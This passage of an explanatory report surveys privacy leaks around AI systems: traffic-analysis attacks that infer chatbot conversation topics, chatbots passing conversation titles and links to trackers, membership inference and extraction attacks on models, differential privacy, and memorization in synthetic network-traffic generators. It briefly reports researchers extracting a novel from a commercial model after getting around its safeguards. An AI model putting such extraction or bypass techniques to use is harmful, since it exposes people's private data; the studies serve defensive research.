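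McDonald and Bar Or projected that if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, a classifier could catch 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. The projection rests on a small test, since the published figures fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. With that many, one false alarm would cut the projected precision from 100 percent to 10.5 percent for a classifier that catches half the target conversations, and 10.5 percent is the figure listed for several models.

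A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,340 tries could have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.13 percent. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 were a target and the classifier caught 20 percent of the targets, less than 2 percent of the conversations it flagged would be targets. The researchers caution that they extrapolated from their test and that real traffic may be noisier, though they also expect an observer with more training data to do better. The ranking scores are solid evidence that traffic reveals a conversation's topic, but there is much weaker evidence that someone could find one conversation in 10,000 without mistakes.

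#### What the providers changed

The researchers began notifying the providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered. All the scores predate the fixes, so they don't describe those four companies' services today.

OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a response, so that the size of the piece no longer matches the size of its words. The internet company Cloudflare had already done this in 2024, after Roy Weiss and colleagues showed that an observer could reconstruct parts of chatbot responses from token lengths. In a test on Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini, the padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent.

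McDonald and Bar Or judged that this seemingly small improvement probably removes the practical risk from current methods, and their projections support this. For every model on which the best classifier scored below 94 percent, they projected that at most 4 percent of alarms would be correct if the classifier caught a tenth of the target conversations and there were 10,000 other conversations for each target.

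Providers can also send several tokens together, which hides the size of each one. In a simulation, groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models, but GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent four or five tokens at a time, were still among the easiest to classify. A third defense, dummy packets, cut GPT-4o mini's score by about five points but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

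#### Later tests

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that defenses are patchy outside the largest companies. Of the seven common ways of running a chatbot service they examined, only one had full defenses. Enough information remained in the traffic to identify the topics of medical and legal conversations about 90 percent of the time.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a public dataset of 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. The researchers removed internet addresses, on which traffic classifiers often rely, and tried to sort the prompts into six types, such as summarizing, writing code and solving math problems. They report 76.7 percent accuracy, against 16.7 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 67 percent in a stricter test that used only the responses to prompts that were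 not in the training data. The test left out the prompts themselves because their lengths would have been a shortcut, since people who want a summary usually paste in a long text.

The researchers also removed one kind of information at a time. Without packet sizes, accuracy in the strict test fell from 67 to 59 percent, and without timing it fell to 60 percent. Each partly makes up for the loss of the other, which helps explain why hiding packet sizes with padding still leaves some information exposed.

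These results are narrower than Whisper Leak's. The researchers hosted the models themselves instead of testing commercial services with their current defenses. They also assumed that every prompt belonged to one of the six types, so the classifier never had to recognize a prompt that fit none of them. A type of task is usually less private than a topic. However, in a separate experiment with teams of AI agents, a classifier told ten kinds of task apart about 85 percent of the time, and those kinds included clinical reasoning and contract analysis.

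The study's classifiers had a record of every packet. When the researchers gave them only the total volume of a response, accuracy fell to 37 percent, and with only its rate it was 42 percent. Both results are still better than guessing. A flow record keeps totals of this kind but drops the packet sequence, and one record may cover several exchanges. So a developer who trains on flow records holds considerably less information about content than one who trains on full packet logs, even though both can call their data metadata. However, a flow record also includes the server's address, which the researchers had removed.

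### Words inside addresses and titles

Web addresses can contain whatever someone typed, as in the library search for signs of Parkinson's, so no classifier is needed to work it out. Many sites also put the subject of a page in its title. Advertising and analytics companies collect addresses and titles by default through trackers, small programs that website owners add to their pages to count visits or measure advertising.

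Chatbot services use the same trackers on pages where people discuss their health and finances. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots in a browser and searched the resulting traffic for those words, the conversation's title and address, and the test account's name and email. Five services, including Claude, Gemini and Kimi, put the prompt or a keyword from it in the page title. Kimi's title went to Google's advertising system, and Claude's went to Intercom, which supplies its customer-support messenger. Genspark displayed a map, and the web address it used to request the map from Google contained the whole prompt.

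Fifteen of the 20 chatbots sent the conversation's address or identifier to an outside company. Three also sent readable text from the prompt and the response to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what visitors see so that site owners can replay it. The private modes some chatbots offer greatly reduced the tracking.

#### The IMDEA Networks study

In a September 2026 manuscript, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues looked more closely at nine large services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. Most of the team works at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. According to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, they ran the tests in Spain in May with health questions, and varied the cookie choices, the account type and whether the user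 shared the conversation.

Six of the nine web versions, and three of the eight Android apps, passed on links, titles, prompts or screenshots. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, breaks down the findings for the web versions:

| What left the browser | Which services | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the conversation | Five of the nine | Nine trackers |
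| Title of the conversation | Three of the nine | Nine companies or services, including Meta, TikTok and Google's DoubleClick |
| Prompt and screenshot | Grok, when the user shared a conversation | Meta and TikTok |
| Conversation's identifier | ChatGPT and Claude | Datadog, a monitoring company |

The chatbot writes the title as a summary of what the user asked, so a title can disclose a diagnosis or a plan to quit a job. If only the logged-in account holder can open a link, it works only as an identifier, which lets a tracker recognize the same conversation again. But anyone could open Grok's links unless the user changed a setting, and Perplexity made the conversations of users without accounts public, so whoever had one of those links could read the whole conversation. The researchers informed xAI, which makes Grok, in April, and the links were still public on September 10. Perplexity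 stopped sending links to Meta on April 3.

Some of this data came with cookies or scrambled email addresses that can link it to an existing advertising profile. Scrambling gives little protection here, because a company that already has someone's email address can scramble it the same way and compare the results.

Refusing cookies helped only partly. Rijo reports that about 81 percent of the outside services stayed active, and trackers at four of the nine chatbots kept collecting data. For Claude, refusal stopped the Meta tracker, the Datadog data and the forwarding of events to eleven advertising platforms. Paid accounts showed no clear advantage over free ones, and the study left out business plans. In IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, which announced earlier results for four services, co-author Aniketh Girish pointed out that users see nothing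 about the tracking in the interface.

ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, a critique of those earlier results, objected that the researchers had no evidence that trackers read any conversations, and that only Grok's links and some of Perplexity's could have given access to the text. The objection is fair for links, because receiving a link isn't the same as opening it. It is weaker for titles and prompts, where the company has the content as soon as the data arrives, whether or not anyone looks at it.

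The counts also depend on how researchers define a third party. IMDEA's team found that all nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, while Jazlan and colleagues found that Gemini and Meta AI contacted none. Much of the difference comes from Google's and Meta's own trackers, which IMDEA's team counted as third parties even on the companies' own chatbots, and Jazlan's team didn't. IMDEA's team analyzed each configuration only once, after pilot runs gave consistent results.

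Leaks of conversation data to trackers seem to extend well beyond the famous chatbots. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested the websites of 42 chatbots, including specialized ones for health, law and education, in *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). Half sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word.

An analytics company stores the page addresses and titles it receives alongside those from shops and newspapers. Anyone who later trained a model on this data could describe it as browsing metadata, and a filter that removed names and email addresses would not remove "pregnancy test near me". A developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping only the site name from each address and discarding titles, much as Bird and colleagues did with Firefox histories. This removes the typed words and the links to conversations, but not site names that are sensitive in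 themselves, such as an alcohol helpline's.

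## How can one tell whether a model has kept its training data?

A model trained on records of site visits may have learned only that few people contact an alcohol helpline at 2 a.m., or it may have retained one particular visit. Researchers test how the model behaves to find out which, because nobody can tell by reading the millions or billions of numbers it consists of.

### What the tests look for

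Researchers detect memorization, a model's retention of specific training records, by testing what they can learn from the model. Extraction means getting the model to output parts of its training data. Membership inference means guessing whether a given record was in that data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) defines attribute inference as using the model and part of a record to infer the rest.

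If a generative model output the flow record of the household that contacted the helpline, that would be extraction. Someone who already had the record, perhaps from the home router's log, could use membership inference to learn whether the developer had trained on it. Someone who knew only the household's address and the time of the connection could try to infer the destination.

A successful test matters more when the tester needed to know less beforehand. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes this point about models trained on patients' records. Detecting that a patient's record was in the training data isn't automatically a privacy harm, especially if the data is de-identified, but it would be far more worrying if it required much less information about the patient.

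Most membership tests start from the model's error on a record. Training reduces that error, so a model usually fits its training records slightly better than similar records it did not train on. A small error proves little by itself, though, because some records are easy to predict. A model of network traffic will fit an ordinary connection to a popular site well whether or not it trained on that connection.

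Stronger tests correct for this with reference models, which the tester trains on similar data, some with the record in question and some without it. The best-known, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), fits one bell curve to the record's scores from the models trained on it and another to its scores from the rest. It then compares how likely the score from the model being tested is under each curve. Suppose the record's scores average 3 in the first group and 1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the model being tested gives the record a score of 2.8, that score is about five times as likely if the model trained on the record as if it didn't.

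A test that finds little memorization may simply be weak. LiRA normally reduces a text to one overall score, which ignores how the model's errors on neighboring words are related. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) took those relations into account and detected up to 87.5 times as much memorization.

Developers can also plant canaries, made-up records whose later appearance they can measure. They know for certain which canaries were in the training data, but the choice of canary affects the result. Rossi and colleagues used ordinary text to measure typical memorization and random sequences to measure something close to the worst case. In a traffic dataset, the equivalent of a random sequence might be an invented household that is online at strange hours and visits sites nobody else does.

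### What the tester can see

Members of the public who use a chatbot see only its answers. Some services, and all models with published weights, also let users see the probability the model gave each word, which most membership tests need. People inside the company can also examine the model's weights and intermediate calculations. Researchers call access to outputs alone "black-box" and access to everything "white-box".

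*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that access to a model's internals sometimes improves membership tests, but only marginally, because the model's final error on a record is the best single clue. Knowing the training data helps an insider more. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) includes the full training set in its definition of white-box access, which it describes as unrealistic for an attacker but suitable for a developer's own checks. A developer can hold some records back from training and plant others, and so know exactly when a test is right.

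Outsiders rarely know whether a model has kept its training data. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reports that a test using only text outputs caught 42 percent of members (texts used in training) at a 5 percent false-positive rate, averaged over GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. The models' makers don't publish their training data, so the figure depends on how well the researchers sorted texts into members and non-members. A common shortcut is to sort by publication date, but older and newer texts also differ in subject and style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which simple programs with no access to the model beat the membership tests on several published benchmarks.

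### Average accuracy and false alarms

Suppose a developer holds records of 20,000 people, trains on half of them, and tries two membership tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged, out of 10,000 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| Non-members flagged, out of 10,000 | 4,500 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 99.9% |

Both tests classify 55 percent of the people correctly, barely better than chance. But Test A gives almost no information about any individual, while Test B identifies 1,000 people with near certainty. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts Test B's many missed members as heavily as its correct findings.

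The two tests differ in their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members a test catches when it may wrongly flag only, say, 1 percent of non-members. Test B catches at least 10 percent of members under that limit. Test A would catch about 1.2 percent if the developer discarded its flags at random until only 100 non-members were still flagged.

A real case resembles Test B. *TRAP* (2026) describes an audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues in which the overall test barely beat chance. For some patients, however, membership could be inferred almost perfectly, a risk that the average result hid. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

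Many studies report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It can hide a small group of members who are badly exposed.

Even when a test has a low false-positive rate, the share of its flags that are right depends on how many of the tested records are members, meaning they were in the training data. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, recalculated the results of a well-known early test whose flags were right 97 percent of the time when half the records were members. If only a tenth were members, its flags would be right 78 percent of the time.

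### The limit that differential privacy sets

A test can show that a model leaks its training data, but a model that passes may still leak in ways a better test would find. Differential privacy limits what any test could reveal about one record, because it mathematically caps how much that record can change the trained model. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the cap.

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many possible models. Imagine training with a certain record and then without it. Training is differentially private if, for every such record and every set S of possible models:

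P(model is in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model is in S, without the record) + δ

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. When ε is close to zero, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so one can learn almost nothing from the model about whether the record was in the training data.

The limit on membership tests follows in one step. Let S be all the models for which a given test would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

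true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This applies to every possible test, including those not yet invented, and to testers who can see the model's weights. The table gives the maximum true-positive rates when δ is negligible.

| ε | At a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.55% |
| 8 | No limit | 29.8% |
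| 24 | No limit | No limit |

At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the guarantee disappears once ε passes about 4.6, where e^ε reaches 100. A developer who announces that it used differential privacy without giving ε has therefore promised very little. A model trained with ε at 24 may still leak nothing in practice, but the formula no longer rules out a leak. The formula also gives a minimum ε from test results. If a test identifies 20 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate, the true ε must be at least about 3, leaving aside δ and sampling error.

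To provide differential privacy, developers usually cap each record's influence during training and add random noise, which makes the model less accurate and training slower. They must also decide what counts as one record. If ε is 0.1 for each flow record and a household has 1,000 of them, the guarantee for the whole household weakens to an ε of 100, which is too weak to be useful. To protect the household, the developer must cap the combined influence of its records, and so needs to know which records belong to it. A developer who deletes every identifier before training may be unable to do this.

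### What language models retain

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted random sequences, called canaries, in the training data of text models and measured whether the models retained them. They reported that memorization began early in training and that standard remedies for overtraining were not enough to prevent it, in a passage quoted in Domingo-Ferrer's *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025). Only differential privacy eliminated it, with some loss of quality. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted real names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2 using queries alone, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts.

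According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), models are more likely to memorize sequences that are rare or that appear many times in the training data, larger models memorize more, and longer prompts draw out more memorized text. A sequence can be both rare and repeated, such as an unusual phone number copied onto 50 web pages.

#### Single documents

Membership is hard to detect for text that a large model processed only once among billions of words. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to give LiRA the best possible chance. The largest had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. When one model went through its data ten times instead of once, the AUC reached 0.797.

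*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best test had an average score of 0.68. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then leveled off.

In the cleanest experiment, Banaei and colleagues repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and methods. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to include. As a reference, they used the institute's own model, which was trained on the same data apart from the substitutions. This is an ideal reference that no real attacker would have. For new documents that the model processed once, the AUC was 0.767, but the basic test identified only 3.8 percent of the included documents at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Better scoring and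 a separate threshold for each source of text raised this to 31.4 percent. Without any reference model, the tests did little better than chance.

At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test caught most of the inserted papers once the model had processed them somewhere between four and eight times. Averaging the scores of 20 documents that were either all in or all out of the training data also helped greatly, giving an AUC of 0.99. The AUC was almost as high with a reference model that a well-resourced outsider could train.

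These two results matter for metadata because a person rarely contributes just one record. A year of a household's traffic contains many near-identical records, such as those of the same devices contacting the same servers every evening. A flow record is far shorter than a scientific paper and probably provides much less evidence, so the figures for documents don't carry over directly. But a test for the whole household, known as source-level membership inference, can combine evidence from many records. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found a related effect in medical models, whose predictions also shifted on later records of patients they had trained on, even though those later records weren't in the training data.

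#### Getting the text out

A test can show that a model trained on a record even when the record is hard to extract from the model. Hayes and colleagues ranked texts by how likely they were to have been in one model's training data, and 713 of the top 1,000 had been. Extracting even the most exposed of them with 90 percent confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

Text that appears in many places on the internet is far easier to extract. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in 2025, mostly on books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorized. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. Without that step, they recovered 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent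 from xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most of their experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

Tests that count only exact copies miss some leakage. In one example in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the measured chance of an exact copy of a passage was zero, but the chance of a copy with a few small changes was 86 percent. Exact copying also doesn't reliably predict what someone can learn by asking ordinary questions, according to research cited in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found that birthdays, email addresses and home addresses were especially prone to leak from current models.

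#### Fine-tuning

Developers who hold sensitive records usually fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch, as Atlassian may do with its metadata. *TRAP* cites evidence that fine-tuned models leak personal information at higher rates. Fine-tuning data is usually a small set that the model processes several times at the end of training, and all three conditions favor memorization. However, Jebreel and Sánchez found that starting from an already trained model made LiRA less effective. The findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. A model fine-tuned on a hospital's records may leak less about them than one trained on those records alone, and still leak far more about them than about the web pages it was first trained on.

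### The case that the risk is overstated

Domingo-Ferrer argues that European rules greatly exaggerate the danger of releasing a trained model by treating it as about as risky as releasing its data. His central argument is that a membership test does not by itself prove that a particular person's record was used. Suppose Alice knows her neighbor Neil's age, job and postcode and wants to know whether he was in a training set. If a test shows that a matching record was there, it may belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. Alice could be sure only if the set covered the whole population, in which case she would already know that Neil was in it. To learn something new, such as his income, she would also need all the matching records to show similar incomes.

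The reasoning holds for records with a few common attributes, but metadata is often more distinctive. A few known times and places are usually enough to single out a phone user, so a matching location trace would rarely belong to anyone but Neil. The argument also treats an inference as a threat only if it is certain. Jebreel and colleagues concede that weaker inferences can provide leads for further investigation, and an employer or a suspicious spouse may act on a lead. Domingo-Ferrer's argument is stronger where a company trains on data from all its customers by default. Learning that a customer was in the training set then reveals almost nothing, although learning that one particular call was in it could reveal a great deal.

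Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 published tests in 61 combinations of test and dataset. When a tenth of the records were members, meaning they had been in the training data, at least 95 percent of the flags were correct in only 16 combinations. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 attacked overfitted models, which were more than ten percentage points less accurate on new data than on their training data. No test met all of the review's conditions, which included not needing too much computation. The review is a serious criticism of how researchers have advertised these tests, but it is less reassuring about individuals, because one recent method caught between 1.4 and 3.5 percent of members in three image datasets with no false alarms. The computation condition also matters less for a developer testing its own small model than for an outsider.

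Jebreel and Sánchez add that LiRA is weaker against models trained with the usual precautions against overfitting. When they repeated the training, the records it flagged at very strict thresholds also varied greatly. A developer therefore can't run the test once, delete the flagged records and assume the rest are safe.

In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), Mireshghallah and Li argue that memorization gets too much attention relative to other privacy risks. They examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that nearly half dealt with leakage of training data. Less than 8 percent dealt with AI agents that disclose data, models that infer personal traits, or tools that gather scattered facts about someone. They call word-for-word reproduction of pre-training data an "overrated" threat, particularly for text that appears fewer than four times, but consider the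 risk from fine-tuning real. Since the count measures only research attention, they also point to harmful incidents, such as the exposure of a DeepSeek database with more than a million log lines, including chat histories. No one needed to attack a model to read those, and a developer who stores years of metadata for training runs the same kind of risk.

A privacy consultant who blogs as Ted argues in *Five things privacy experts know about AI* that all but the simplest models memorize training data by default, that determined attackers can usually extract it, and that differential privacy is the only robust protection. The evidence on single documents is much more mixed. His position is strongest as a warning against relying on failed attacks as a sign that data is safe, since Rossi and colleagues found far more memorization by improving the test.

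Domingo-Ferrer's doubts about reconstructing training data also depend on the kind of data. An attacker can't try every possible essay or photograph, and has no simple way to confirm that a plausible one was in the training set. He accepts that guessing is practical, at least for part of the data, when the records are rows in a table and each column has a limited range of values. Much metadata takes that form. Nobody could try every combination of times, addresses and byte counts in a flow record, but someone who already knows most of the fields may have only a short list of destinations left to test.

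## Do generative models trained on traffic records and tables reproduce them?

Network operators rarely share their traffic records because the records show who contacted whom. Some instead train a generative model on the records and share its output, called synthetic traffic, so that other people can, for example, develop an intrusion detector without handling customer data. *Understanding Privacy and Quality Tradeoffs in Synthetic Network Data*, by Chu, MacMillan and colleagues, describes a company that can't send traffic records across a border because of privacy laws, so it trains a model where the records are and exports the model's output.

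Generative models trained on network traffic are a good test of the claim that a model trained on metadata holds nothing sensitive. Most learn only from packet headers, which hold addresses, ports, sizes and control settings but not the content being sent. Researchers have still found that some of these models repeat real addresses. Their output can also show whose traffic they learned from, even when it contains no real addresses.

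The generators differ in how they represent a packet, which affects what they retain:

- NetSSM treats a packet as a string of bytes and learns to predict the next byte, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word.
- TrafficLLM does the same with hexadecimal digits, each worth half a byte, but produces only the first packet of each connection.
- NetDiffusion converts up to 1,024 packets into an image, with one pixel for each bit, and fine-tunes an image generator on such images. It leaves out IP addresses.
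- NetShare is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one part produces rows of header values and another learns to tell them from real ones.

### Real addresses in synthetic traffic

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, trained all four generators on five public datasets. Each dataset held between 480 and 1,103 captures (recordings of traffic) of up to 2,000 packets each. To make conditions hard for an attacker, the researchers trained every model except NetDiffusion on just one pass through its data, and based the main tests on the models' outputs, not their internal workings. The prompt for NetSSM and TrafficLLM was only a label, such as "Netflix".

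According to the paper's abstract, someone could recover up to 100 percent of network identifiers, but the introduction gives a figure of up to 35 percent. The figures seem to describe different kinds of address. An IP address marks a point on the internet, and each dataset contains thousands of them. At worst, a generator reproduced a little over 35 percent of the source IP addresses in its training data. A MAC address belongs to a device's network hardware and is normally visible only on the local network, so a dataset may contain very few. The researchers mapped the 100 busiest exchanges between MAC addresses in the real traffic and in NetSSM's output. In the worst cases, the two maps showed the same devices and the same links between them, so NetSSM could reproduce the whole of a small local network.

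The IP addresses are still solid evidence of memorization. On four of the five datasets, more than 80 percent of the source addresses NetSSM produced appeared in its training data. There are about four billion possible addresses, so this can't be chance, except perhaps in the few ranges that home and office networks everywhere reuse.

Addresses that appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data were much more likely to reappear in the output. Tran and colleagues see this mainly as a threat to important servers. It could also affect households, because a home's address appears in every record of its traffic and may pass 1,000 appearances within days.

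The models seldom reproduced exact times and sizes, because these vary from packet to packet. They did reproduce the overall spread of values such as packet size. The researchers count this as leakage because these values can help identify an operating system. But people who use synthetic traffic consider the same match a sign of quality, and a correct average reveals little about any one person.

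The researchers also measured extraction, counting an output as extracted if ten tokens in a row matched the training data. An earlier study of chatbots by Milad Nasr and colleagues required 50. A token is the unit each model works in, so ten tokens are ten bytes for NetSSM, five bytes for TrafficLLM and ten bits for NetDiffusion. On four datasets, at least 40 percent of the outputs from both NetSSM and TrafficLLM met this standard, and on some more than 80 percent did. NetDiffusion's outputs never did, even though ten bits allow only 1,024 combinations and almost any output should contain a match. The researchers presumably counted differently for NetDiffusion.

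A ten-byte match is weak evidence of memorization in packet headers, which are full of standard values. For example, many Windows computers open a connection with the same twelve bytes of settings, and a model could repeat these without having memorized anyone's traffic. However, the matches clustered where the headers hold MAC and IP addresses. A ten-byte match that starts at the 27th byte covers the IP addresses at both ends of a connection and a port number, so it shows that two particular machines communicated. Still, the percentages give the share of outputs that contain a short match, not the share of training records that someone could recover.

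### Did the test recognize captures or kinds of traffic?

In their best membership inference result, Tran and colleagues identified 88 percent of the training captures at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Banaei and colleagues, using an almost ideal reference model, had identified only 31 percent of the documents that a language model had processed once.

The design of the test probably explains much of the difference. The researchers set aside two types of traffic from each dataset as the non-members and drew all the members from the other types. A model trained on video calls and film streaming but never on file downloads will predict video calls better than downloads, even calls it didn't train on. A test that compares the two will therefore score well just by recognizing the type of traffic.

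The way the researchers trained their attack makes this more likely. To teach a classifier what a member looks like, they used captures that the generator had never processed but that belonged to the same types as its training data. The classifier therefore could not learn the mark that training leaves on an individual capture. Another result supports the same interpretation. Doubling the training data raised detection by up to 50 percentage points. More data normally gives each record less influence, but it would help a model learn each type of traffic better.

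Chu and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing members and non-members from the same type of traffic, such as calls on Webex. They divided two public datasets into six types, three for operating systems and three for video-call services. For each type and generator, they trained ten reference models on captures they had chosen, so they knew which ones each model was trained on. They then trained a classifier to tell members from non-members by the models' internal scores. Each capture was only ten packets long.

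| Generator | Members correctly identified | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NetSSM | 90–98% | 1–5% |
| NetShare | 87–98% | 0–20% |
| NetDiffusion | 33–68% | 33–68% |

This is much better evidence that NetSSM and NetShare retain individual captures. But the conditions were more favorable to the attacker, who could see inside the model, and NetSSM was trained on its data ten times instead of once. It remains unclear how well a fair test would work if the model had been trained on each capture only once and the attacker could see only its output.

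The failure against NetDiffusion doesn't prove that the model is safe. Chu and colleagues call the result inconclusive and suggest that the model had little to learn from its training images. Most of each image is a single color that stands for unused header fields. The images carried on average 0.03 bits of information per pixel value, compared with about 7 for ordinary photographs in a standard collection.

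### What happened when the researchers removed the addresses

Tran and colleagues tried to protect the training data of NetSSM, the generator that leaked most, by altering it. They replaced every address with one constant, gave each address a consistent pseudonym, or blanked out the last part of each address. Separately, they added random noise to fields such as packet size. They tested captures that mix many connections and captures of a single connection. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

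| Change to the training data | Extraction, many connections | Extraction, one connection | Membership detection, many connections | Membership detection, one connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant address | −43 | −91 | −3 | −38 |
| Pseudonyms | −43 | −91 | −18 | −14 |
| Last part blanked | −43 | −91 | +2 | −23 |
| Noise, ε = 1 | +4 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | −8 | 0 | +7 | −3 |

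All three treatments of addresses cut extraction to zero. They left the standard header bytes unchanged, which suggests that those bytes caused few of the earlier matches.

The finding of zero matches is less reassuring about pseudonyms. A model trained with one constant address would repeat it in almost every packet, and those repeats would have counted as matches if the researchers had compared the output with the altered training data. They must have compared it with the original data, and a model can't output an address it never received. NetSSM may well still have repeated pseudonymized records, and anyone who knew which household a pseudonym stood for could still link those records to it.

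Membership detection fell much less, and in one case it rose slightly. We would expect this from a test that partly detects the type of traffic, since film streaming has similar sizes whatever the addresses are. The treatments also made the synthetic traffic less useful. Classifiers trained on it to recognize devices or services lost 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, with the largest loss from the constant address.

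### Recognizing a source by its habits

A company may care more about whether a particular customer's traffic was in the training data than about whether a single capture was. *Assessing User Privacy Leakage in Synthetic Packet Traces* (Jin, He and Apostolaki, 2025) introduces TraceBleed, a test for this. It treats each IP address as a stand-in for a person or device and requires some earlier traffic from that address. In the paper's example, someone who controls a café's router records a customer's browsing, then looks for signs of the same customer in synthetic traffic released by the customer's home internet provider.

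TraceBleed uses only the sizes of packets and the time between them. A program learns to place stretches of traffic from the same source close together and those from different sources far apart. It then measures how close the known source's traffic is to the nearest traffic in the synthetic data. One close match could be a coincidence, so the test gives a result of "yes" or "no" only when the number of close or distant matches is statistically unusual.

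The method worked well on real traffic without any addresses. In three datasets, from an internet backbone, a Japanese provider and a data center, the later stretch most similar to a source's traffic came from that source 83 to 90 percent of the time. The rate was 75 percent in one dataset of simulated users and 57 percent in another. Replacing addresses with pseudonyms would not have hidden these sources.

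The results on synthetic traffic were much weaker. Jin and colleagues counted a generator as leaking if TraceBleed's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher than the score from flipping a coin for each source. Counting each privacy setting as a separate generator, 78 percent leaked on the backbone and data center traffic, and 11 to 33 percent leaked on the other datasets. RealTabFormer, a table generator built on the language model GPT-2, was the worst. The version that produces one packet at a time leaked on at least four of the five datasets, and the accounts in the paper conflict on the fifth.

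Beating a coin flip is an easy standard. In the backbone dataset, 26 of the 45 sources were in the training data. A coin flip scores 0.54, but answering "yes" for every source scores 0.73, so a generator can count as leaking even if the test does worse than always answering "yes". Precision is more informative. When TraceBleed classified a source as part of the training data, it was right about 58 percent of the time, against 38 percent for guessing. This is a real signal, but the researchers go too far in calling such an attacker highly confident, since 42 percent of the accusations would be false.

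#### More output, more leakage

Leakage grew with the amount of synthetic data released. When the researchers released ten times as much traffic as the generator had trained on, instead of an equal amount, the F1 score rose by 59 percent on average, and by 83 percent for generators with differential privacy. A larger release contains more traffic in the style of each source, so there is more to match.

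Tran and colleagues found no such effect when they doubled the output of their generators. One reason is that they measured extraction as the share of outputs containing a copied string, which stays the same if outputs and copies both double. The share of real addresses that appeared in the outputs didn't rise either, probably because the models kept repeating the same common ones. TraceBleed instead accumulates evidence about a source from everything in the release.

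Jin and colleagues also proposed a defense, TracePatch, which edits the synthetic data without changing the generator. The company runs TraceBleed on its own synthetic data, finds the stretches that resemble a real source too closely, and shifts packet timings and sizes until the resemblance fades. A solver keeps totals such as the length of each connection close to their original values. This lowered TraceBleed's score to below chance but reduced realism by 9 percent. Because TracePatch was built to beat TraceBleed, a different test might still succeed. When the release was ten times the size of the training data, TracePatch lowered the score by only 0.6 percent, compared with 12 percent when the two were the same size.

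### Why the studies disagree about differential privacy

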